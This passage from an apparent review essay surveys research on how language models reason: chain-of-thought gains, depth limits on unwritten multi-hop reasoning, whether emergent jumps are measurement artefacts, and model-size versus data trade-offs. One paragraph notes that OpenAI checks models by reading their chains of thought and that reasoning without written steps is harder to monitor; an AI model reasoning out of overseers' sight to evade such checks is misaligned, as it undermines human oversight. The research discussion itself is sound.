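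*Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey, repeated the finding that chains of thought bring no gain below 100 billion parameters, but noted that Codex did much better than GPT-3 at the same size. It suggested that the quality of the pretraining data might matter too.

The threshold therefore depended on the training data and method as well as on size. Size and compute still matter when the data and method are fixed, but with better training text, performance starts to rise in smaller models.

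### Why written steps help

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each take the previous layer's output as input. A mechanism called attention lets the model combine information from different tokens within a layer, but results only move up the stack. A model with 32 layers, which is typical for 8 billion parameters, therefore has at most 32 sequential stages to compute its next token, however hard the question is.

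In the problem about Beth's cookies, a model that answers directly has to find the number of cookies and divide it by 16 in a single pass. It has to compute the first result in a low enough layer for a higher one to use it. If the model writes "96 cookies" first, those words become part of its input, so the result is available from the bottom layer in the next pass. Each written token adds another pass, so 50 tokens increase the longest possible chain of dependent operations from 32 layers to about 1,600. That is an upper limit, since many words in a chain of thought carry no intermediate result.

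Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on GSM8K by changing what the model wrote:

- **Dots:** the model wrote a row of dots, one for each character of the equation it needed, and then its answer. It scored about the same as when it answered directly.
- **Reasoning after the answer:** the model gave its answer first and the chain of thought afterwards. This didn't help either, so the examples don't work merely by reminding the model of relevant knowledge.
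- **Equation only:** this helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is often the hard part.

The result with dots fits the explanation about sequential work. The dots give the model more tokens to compute with, but they don't depend on its earlier computation, so they can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. The test isn't conclusive, though, because the models weren't trained to use dots this way.

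Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, proved a formal limit for questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Each relation in the question is a hop, so this one has two. They showed that a transformer which answers questions with k hops directly needs at least this many layers:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, p is the number of bits in each stored value, d is the number of values the model keeps for each token, and H is the number of attention units in each layer.

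The proof relies on word order. A transformer can't use later tokens when processing earlier ones, and the question names Jennifer last, so the model has to process the relations before it reaches the name they apply to. All the information it needs about the relations must then reach the last four tokens through attention, which can carry at most 4LpdH bits. For some sets of relations, there are so many possible combinations that telling them apart takes at least k/2 bits. So 4LpdH must be at least k/2, which rearranges to the formula.

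The theorem assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on the person in the question, and that the number of hops, k, is no more than the number of people minus two. It covers only the worst case, since some sets of relations have shortcuts. The constants also make the bound very loose. For the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers, 12 attention units per layer and 768 values per token, the formula would allow about 14 million hops with 16-bit values. The theorem shows that the required depth eventually grows in proportion to the number of hops, but it can't explain why real models fail at two or three.

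*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) mentions another formal result, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which limits how much sequential computation a transformer can do without writing it down. In the paper's own experiments on grade-school mathematics, correct answers often came with invalid written steps, especially on harder problems, so a better score with a chain of thought doesn't prove that the model got its answer by the steps it wrote. In an earlier small sample, however, Wei and colleagues found valid reasoning in 48 of 50 correct answers from the largest LaMDA model.

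### Two hops without writing

Modern models often fail at two-hop reasoning when they don't write out the steps, and greater size helps less than one might expect. The number of layers can't be the only limit, because any modern model should have enough for two hops.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model that reasons its way to the answer must first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. To test the first hop, they checked whether the model's internal state pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder after this phrase than after a similar phrase about a different song. To test the second, they artificially strengthened that internal signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer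 to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder. Chance is 50% in both tests, and these are the results for the best layer:

| Model size | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% |

The larger models were better at working out whom the question was about, but no better at using that to find the answer. These percentages count changes in the right direction, not correct answers. They also cover only one route through the model, so Yang and colleagues say the percentages may underestimate its ability. The figures are averages, and results differ widely between types of question. For prompts that ask for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the second-hop figure was above 80% at all three sizes.

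A possible reason for these differences is that some facts appear together in the training text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled for this by training models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. They tested the models on people whose biographies had given only single facts. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters answered 93% to 94% of the single-fact questions correctly. On two-hop questions, such as the birthday of a person's friend, all three scored 1%.

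The researchers also tried adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the smallest model's pretraining text. The score on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but for everyone else it stayed at 1% to 2%. The model seems to have learned to combine facts about particular people rather than facts in general. The added statements helped only if some of them left out the name of the person in the middle, as the test questions did. The score on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% throughout.

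Yao and colleagues measured how much training each extra hop takes. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on facts about 500 people and 20 relations, along with a sample of the possible questions, and tested it on the rest. The table shows the smallest number of training questions that brought accuracy above 80%. They tried only 20,000 questions and a few multiples of that, so the figures are rough.

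| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop required ten times as many training questions. Accuracy also rose suddenly. On three-hop questions, it went from 4.9% with 100,000 training questions to 94.6% with 200,000. On four-hop questions, it went from 6.3% with one million to 100% with two million. These curves look like the flat-then-steep curves on reasoning benchmarks, although here the researchers varied only the amount of training data, not the size of the model.

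The model needed most of the extra training data because the relations could be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Teaching the easier questions first also helped, cutting the data needed for four hops from 100 times the original amount to 5 times. A model that writes down the name at each hop should avoid needing most of the extra data, because it only has to look up one fact at a time, and this dataset contains just 8,000 facts.

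All these controlled experiments used very small models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on one to two trillion tokens of good-quality web text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more, each born in the same year as a named person from the first group. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Every fact was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall any from training.

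When the prompt stated the year directly, every model was right at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, where guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, almost all scored within five points of chance. The 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, the score expected from solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. That advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same transformers scored 61% to 62% on MMLU, so a model can do fairly well on a knowledge benchmark with almost no ability to take two simple steps unaided.

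### Unwritten reasoning in larger models

Recent work on more advanced models gives a different impression. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI's models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a loss of 1.95 is a perplexity of about 7. OpenAI studies this because it relies partly on reading chains of thought to check what a model is doing, and a model that can reason without writing is harder to check. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with ability without a chain of thought.

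These findings don't necessarily conflict with the failures at two hops, and the simplest explanation is scale. If the ability only begins to appear at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, it could improve steadily in the much larger models that companies like OpenAI train. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the two-hop task but would then have the same difficulty with three hops.

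A model can also get better at answering directly without combining more steps, since it might recall more facts or have seen the combined answer in its training text. In LLaMA-2, the first hop improved with model size but the second didn't, which could look like progress in reasoning on a test that measured only overall ability.

The training text may also be part of the explanation. Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that a model combines facts better when it has seen them combined. A larger and more varied body of text probably contains more such combinations and also lowers the loss, so the loss and the ability to combine facts would improve together even if neither caused the other. Karmim and colleagues used artificial biographies, so it remains open whether ordinary text has this effect.

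Perplexity is less reliable for comparing models with different architectures. Some of Allen-Zhu's models replaced attention with a form of memory that needs less computation. At 8 billion parameters, all of these had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the standard transformer, but they were worse at recalling a fact from earlier in the prompt.

A model's architecture can also directly change the limit on sequential work. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can perform more steps before writing anything. The LessWrong post cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps.

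A model that reasons better without writing out steps should also use written steps more efficiently. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that can take two hops in each written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in a chain of the same length. Pretraining could therefore raise a chain-of-thought score both by making each step more reliable and by letting each step cover more of the problem.

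## Why can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

Steady improvement can look like a sudden jump because a multi-step answer is right only if every step is right, and because most tests give no credit for a near miss. These two effects explain many, but not all, of the jumps researchers have reported. Some scores stay at chance even under finer measures, and two training runs with the same recipe can produce one model that has an ability and one that doesn't.

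### The claim of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper also says that extrapolating from smaller models' scores could not have predicted the rise. That is a separate claim, since a sharp jump can still be predictable.

On a BIG-bench test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training FLOPs, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion parameters and 10^23 training FLOPs. Sudden jumps also occur outside reasoning tasks. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

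Another example is Word in Context, where a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. The largest version of PaLM beat chance without that change, after training with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs.

According to the paper, the size at which an ability appears can vary between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters performed above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Better training data may be the reason. Four years later, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly.

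### When every step has to be right

Suppose a problem takes n steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. The chance of getting all of them right is p^n.

| Chance of getting one step right | Ten steps all right | Fifty steps all right | Length solved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 1 step |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
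| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 steps |

A trivia question is close to a one-step problem, so its score is roughly p, the chance of getting a single step right, and rises gradually. The score on a fifty-step problem stays near zero while p goes from 50% to 90%, and most of its rise comes in the last few points before p reaches 100%.

The last column comes from setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of problem that the model can solve half the time. A model needs 93.3% accuracy per step to solve ten-step problems half the time, 96.6% for twenty steps and 98.3% for forty, so each doubling of length requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step.

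The same arithmetic leads to the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to twelve benchmarks without a theory to explain it. Suppose that −ln p falls as a power law in compute, a/C^α. The logarithm of p^n is n times the logarithm of p, so for the whole problem:

−ln(accuracy) = na / C^α

This is their formula, with a constant proportional to the number of steps. A larger constant moves the curve towards higher compute but doesn't change its shape on a logarithmic scale. If α is 0.2, a problem with twice as many steps needs 32 times the compute for the same score.

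Compounding can therefore explain why scores on long problems stay near zero for longer, but not, by itself, why the GSM8K score then rises more steeply than the TriviaQA score. The steepness depends on α, so the individual steps in word problems would also have to become reliable faster than the recall of facts does.

### When one error leads to another

In real models, the steps aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total, without writing out any working.

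Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed constant, it would have been at most about 95% per turn, which is lower than its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, but the study covered at most four sizes per family and didn't fit a scaling law.

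To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns if the history was correct, so scale largely solved the problem of length, but these models also got worse when the history contained mistakes. They suggest that this happens because pretraining teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another mistake is more likely after a series of mistakes.

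The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models have had reinforcement learning, which may train them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Their input also leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason this way, while telling them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

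Repeated errors make p^n too optimistic for long tasks. Self-correction has the opposite effect, since a model that notices a mistake can still reach the right answer. The formula is most useful for showing how much small differences in per-step accuracy matter. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the steps were independent, those lengths would correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that would hardly show up on a benchmark of single additions.

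### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

Errors also compound within a single answer, because an exact-match test requires every token to be right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that scoring rules like this one created many of the reported cases of emergence. Its mathematical model uses the calculation above, with tokens in place of steps.

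They tested it by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. By exact match, scores on longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that need adding, deleting or replacing to correct the answer. If the right answer is 8143 and each digit is a token, 8153 is one edit away and 2790 is four edits away. Exact match gives both answers zero. By edit distance, scores improved smoothly with model size.

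The researchers also kept exact-match scoring but used many more questions. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test. With the larger test, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional token in the answer, as p^n predicts.

These results are strong evidence for arithmetic, but they cover only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they can't show much about the shape of a curve. Edit distance can also improve because a model stops writing too many digits, even if it still can't add.

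For other tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues relied mainly on published BIG-bench results. They found that two of its 39 measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent. This would be less striking if most BIG-bench tasks used those two measures. The researchers also note that with about 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families, some jumps could appear by chance.

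The researchers also produced jumps on purpose, using small networks that compress and reconstruct images. Average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose suddenly at a certain network size.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already called this explanation incomplete. A lack of partial credit can't explain why the intermediate steps get better than chance, and jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to grade. Schaeffer and colleagues answer the second point by noting that multiple-choice accuracy is all-or-nothing too. On tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which uses the probability the model gives each option, and the jumps disappeared.

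They conclude, more narrowly than their title suggests, that some reported cases are artefacts of measurement and that language models may still have emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly under one measure and gradually under another. The answer depends on what the score is for. Someone who needs a correct total gets no benefit from a model that gets most of the digits right, so for that person the jump in exact match is real.

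### How wrong options hide the trend

A smooth measure isn't necessarily predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al.) showed this for multiple choice, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely a model's score correlated with its training compute. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always brought a better score on that question. They repeated this at each stage between the model's output and the final mark. The table gives the results for ARC Challenge.

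| Measure | How testers calculate it | Link with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | Logarithm of the answer's probability among everything the model could write | Correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions |
| Probability of the correct answer | e raised to the log-likelihood | Same rank correlations, since the order of the models doesn't change |
| Share among the options | Probability of the correct answer divided by the total for all the options | Correlation above 0.75 on only about 40% of questions |
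| Brier score | Squared gap between each option's share and the truth (1 or 0), added up | Little further change |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Weaker again |

The biggest loss comes when the calculation includes the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong answers 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The correct answer has half of the total, so the model chooses it. A larger model gives the correct answer 4%, but gives one wrong answer 5% and the other two 0.5% each. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen to 40%, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

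Steady improvement can easily look like a sudden jump because larger models tend to give more probability to both right and wrong options. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude, and these differences do not cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer.

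The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but this study found that it barely restores the link with compute. The problem affects both knowledge and reasoning questions when the model chooses from a list of answers. It doesn't apply directly to GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer and the test supplies no incorrect options.

### Scores that stay at chance under finer measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some thresholds are real. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested them at regular intervals during training. They plotted each score against the pretraining loss instead of model size, and found that models of different sizes scored about the same at a given loss.

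Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve tests, including TriviaQA, HellaSwag, the reading exam RACE and WinoGrande. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. None of 28 additional, smaller models trained on up to 500 billion tokens got clearly above chance on these four tests.

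A loss threshold helps explain why emergence seems to happen at different model sizes. With a fixed amount of training text, only models above a certain size reach that threshold, but a smaller model can reach it by training on more text. The 2.2 threshold applies only to these researchers' text and tokenizer, because loss depends on both.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also tracked two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was not progress on the test. On a four-option question, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, although both ignore the question. The models' Brier scores didn't drop below 0.75 until the loss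 reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the earlier LaMDA results. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model scored better than guessing on the four tasks shown. This estimate is plausible but not certain, because they had to infer how the earlier paper had scaled its scores.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker for reasoning than for exams. Du and colleagues didn't apply a graded measure to GSM8K, so compounding errors could explain the flat stretch in its scores. On MMLU, the threshold could partly reflect small models' inability to give the letter that matches their chosen answer. However, RACE uses a similar format, and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to difficulty, but difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain why professional exams and grade-school word problems have the same threshold.

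The number of layers a task requires can also create a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a counterargument to the mirage claim. Changing how performance is measured can't give a model an ability that its architecture rules out. Such limits matter most when a model answers without written steps.

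### Same recipe, different results

Jumps can also come from chance differences between training runs, which most scaling curves hide because they use one run per model size. A number called the random seed sets the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training examples, and developers normally expect it to make little difference.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, most runs either learned a method that worked on longer numbers or clearly failed to, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

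Suppose that 10% of training runs succeed at the smallest model size, 40% at the next and 90% at the largest, and that a successful run always scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%. The average score rises from 9% to 36% to 81%, but a developer who trains one model at each size is most likely to see scores of 0%, 0% and 90%.

The scoring rule didn't cause this split. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly. They also found a minimum size, since single-layer models never learned to handle longer numbers. Some runs succeeded with as few as three layers, well below the size at which most did. A curve based on one run per model size could therefore put the threshold far too high.

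Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers reset the last layers of existing Qwen2.5 models to random values and trained them further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about the level of guessing or higher. A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model wasn't giving valid answers, so the split was mostly about the answer format and is little evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

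In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, a sequence appeared once in full and then again without its last item, which the model had to supply. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different points in training depending on the seed, and on average earlier in larger models.

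In each case, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. Because probability is a graded measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. At the same moment, some of the model's attention units switched from attending to all earlier tokens about equally to attending to specific ones, such as the item to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted these attention patterns into the version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability. This is good evidence that the obstacle was learning which tokens to attend to.

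Overall loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns many individual skills suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and others that language consists of many small skills, and that larger models learn more of them. The loss averages over all the skills, which hides a sudden gain in any one. A reasoning problem may need several skills at once. By the same p^n calculation used for steps, a model with a 50% chance of having learned each of five necessary skills has all five only 3% of the time, and at 90% it has them 59% of the time. This explanation is still a hypothesis for real reasoning tasks, because the experiments with many seeds used small models and simple tasks such as copying and addition.

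### Matching the explanations to the tasks

Compounding errors and exact-match scoring best explain sudden jumps on long calculations, and they are the most likely explanation for much of the flat stretch on GSM8K. Wrong options can explain the curve on multiple-choice tests where the model compares the probabilities of full answers, though they make it erratic more than sudden. Real thresholds are most convincing where a task depends on one mechanism, such as copying an earlier item, using a valid answer format or passing a result through enough layers. None of these explanations is necessary for TriviaQA, because its score averages over thousands of facts that a model can learn separately.

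Several explanations can apply to the same test. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to copy the numbers correctly from the question, carry out every step and present a final answer that the marking program recognizes. It could improve at the steps for a long time and still score zero because it hadn't learned to copy the numbers or to present the answer correctly.

Finding a measure that improves smoothly doesn't let a developer predict when the score will rise. For six BIG-bench tasks, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were close to chance. The improvement didn't indicate the scale at which those scores would rise sharply.

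Even an exact figure for step accuracy isn't enough to forecast how many problems a model will solve. Suppose two models each get 90% of the steps right on a set of ten-step problems. The first makes its errors at random and solves about 35% of the problems. The second gets every step right on nine problems out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth, so it solves 90%. A forecast also has to account for how the errors are distributed and, on multiple-choice tests, how the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options change. To learn how step accuracy relates to the final score, a developer needs results from models that have already begun to score above chance, or a method that doesn't require them.

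## Does reasoning need a different balance of model size and data than knowledge?

For the same amount of training compute, recalling facts seems to benefit more from a larger model, while writing code and solving mathematics seem to benefit more from extra training text. The best evidence comes from comparing knowledge questions with programming tasks, and results for other kinds of reasoning are less consistent. Developers usually choose the model size that minimizes average loss on general text, which may not be the best size for reasoning.

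### How researchers find the best split

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a small model on a lot of text or a large one on less. For example, 6 × 10^18 FLOPs is enough to train a 40-million-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, or a one-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens. To find the best split, researchers train several models of different sizes on the same budget, plot each one's loss against the logarithm of its size and fit a parabola. The lowest point of this parabola, called an isoFLOP curve, gives the best model size for that budget.

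As an invented example, suppose models with 100, 200 and 400 million parameters reach losses of 1.30, 1.20 and 1.26 on this budget. The parabola through these points is lowest at about 218 million parameters, which leaves enough compute to train on 4.6 billion tokens. Researchers then repeat this at larger budgets and fit a power law to the best size at each budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues used this method, among others, to derive their rule for balancing model size and data. That rule minimizes average loss, so the best model size for a single skill could be different.

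### Knowledge questions and code

Roberts and colleagues at Meta looked for such differences at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, using models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They formed their hypotheses on nine test sets, then checked them on ten others. The knowledge tests included TriviaQA, parts of MMLU, and SQuAD, a reading test whose passages they removed so that models had to answer from memory. The code tests ranged from writing short functions to repairing real software. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which gave a usable signal even for models too weak to solve a problem.

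For every knowledge test, the best model was larger than the size that the Llama 3 developers' scaling law gives for minimising average loss. For every code test, the best model was smaller than that size and trained on more data.

The training text could have caused this difference, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. So Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from 11% to 84% and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, training 16 models on each mixture at the smallest budget. More text relevant to a skill lowered the loss on that skill and raised the best model size for it. But when the two skills had equal shares of relevant text, knowledge still needed the larger model. The researchers suggest that code is easier to compress, while memorizing facts takes more capacity.

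The best model size also depends on the validation set, the held-out text used to measure average loss. Roberts and colleagues tried two collections of web pages and one of source code. Loss on the web pages followed the results for knowledge, and loss on the source code followed the results for code. At the smallest budget, switching between these validation sets changed the best size by more than 30% with the standard training mixture, and by nearly 50% with some others. The difference still exceeded 10% at the three largest budgets. Developers who choose a model's size by its loss on web pages therefore get a size that suits recall.

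The study's main limitation is its use of code as a proxy for reasoning. The likelihood a model assigns to a correct program depends partly on syntax and variable names, which it can predict without solving the problem. The tests with different mixtures also covered only the smallest budget, so the comparison at equal shares may not hold for larger models.

### Is mathematics like code?

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, also found that code needs more data. They trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on code alone and fitted a scaling law, which predicted a best ratio of about 150 tokens per parameter at 5.36 × 10^21 FLOPs. They then did three larger training runs at that budget to check the prediction.

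| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The prediction was right, although the losses differ by less than 2%. Luo and colleagues think code needs so much data because it is repetitive and a model has to read a lot of it to find anything new. However, *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) cites an appendix in which Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best split for code leans slightly towards parameters instead. The balance may therefore depend on the particular collection of code.

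The evidence for mathematics comes from comparing existing models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of models from a public leaderboard and estimated how strongly each skill rises with the logarithms of model size and training tokens. MATH, a set of competition problems, depended more on tokens (coefficient 0.77) than on size (0.43), while HellaSwag, a commonsense test, depended more on size (0.84) than on tokens (0.38). BBH, a set of logical and linguistic reasoning tasks, also depended more on size (0.66) than on tokens (0.45), so not all reasoning tests behave like mathematics.

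These coefficients are a poor basis for choosing the size of an actual model. For a budget of about 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, the fitted formula gives 70 million parameters and 9.5 trillion tokens for mathematics, which is hardly plausible. The formula is almost linear in the logarithms of model size and data, so it puts as much compute as the researchers' limits allow into whichever has the larger coefficient. The models also came from different developers, who may have changed the quality of the training text along with the amount.

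### When larger models reason worse

Larger models can even do worse at reasoning if they train for too long on a limited set of facts. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "A is B's father". Some facts can be deduced from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The researchers left some of these deduced facts out of training and tested whether a model could pick the right one from ten options without writing any steps. The model had to infer the rules from other examples in the graph.

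Training loss fell steadily as the models got larger. After long training, loss on the missing facts fell with model size up to a point, then rose. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. When they used the best version from each training run instead of the last, larger models could match the smaller ones. The experiment therefore shows that extra size stops helping beyond a certain point and does harm only if training goes on too long.

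They define the best size as the smallest model that reaches the lowest loss, and link it to a measure of the graph's complexity called graph search entropy:

H = N(log₂ λ + R)

N is the number of people, places or other entities in the graph. The rest of the formula measures how unpredictable each step of a random walk through the graph is. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked, and log₂ λ measures the uncertainty about which entity comes next. R is the uncertainty about the type of link. If every entity links to eight others, λ is 8 and log₂ λ is 3 bits. If those links are evenly divided among four types, R is 2 bits. A graph with 10,000 entities then has an entropy of 50,000 bits.

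Across the synthetic graphs, the best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of graph search entropy. Doubling the invented graph to 20,000 entities would add about 6.2 million parameters to the best size. This relationship explained 85% of the variation in best size and closely predicted the best size for FB15K-237, a real graph with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts. The slope is equivalent to about 0.008 bits per parameter, far below the two bits per parameter found for stored facts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because graph search entropy measures how hard a graph is to search, not how much information it contains.

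The formula may not apply to ordinary text. Wang and colleagues replaced names with random numbers, which removed any clues in the names themselves. They argue that such clues should reduce the number of parameters a model needs, so their formula would give an upper limit on that number for natural text. When they wrote the facts as English sentences, the trends were noisier. The models also saw the same facts many times. At 1,024 facts per training step, 10,000 steps on a graph the size of FB15K-237 would mean about 33 passes through the data, far more than most pretraining text gets.

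### Do unused parameters help reasoning?

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In each layer, a component called a router sends the token to a few of the available "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. The parameters used for a given token are called active. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so a mixture-of-experts model can be much larger than a dense model that uses about the same compute per token.

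Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, found that adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model helps recall more than reasoning. They trained models to memorize phone books of 100,000 to 3 million invented entries and recorded the largest that each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. Capacity depended on total parameters, and a model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. Extra experts made little difference on finding the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network, where accuracy depended more on active parameters.

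The results were similar for models pretrained on about 65 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on world knowledge, but did worse on mathematics and commonsense. But the dense models used more compute per token, so this comparison doesn't show that adding experts harms reasoning.

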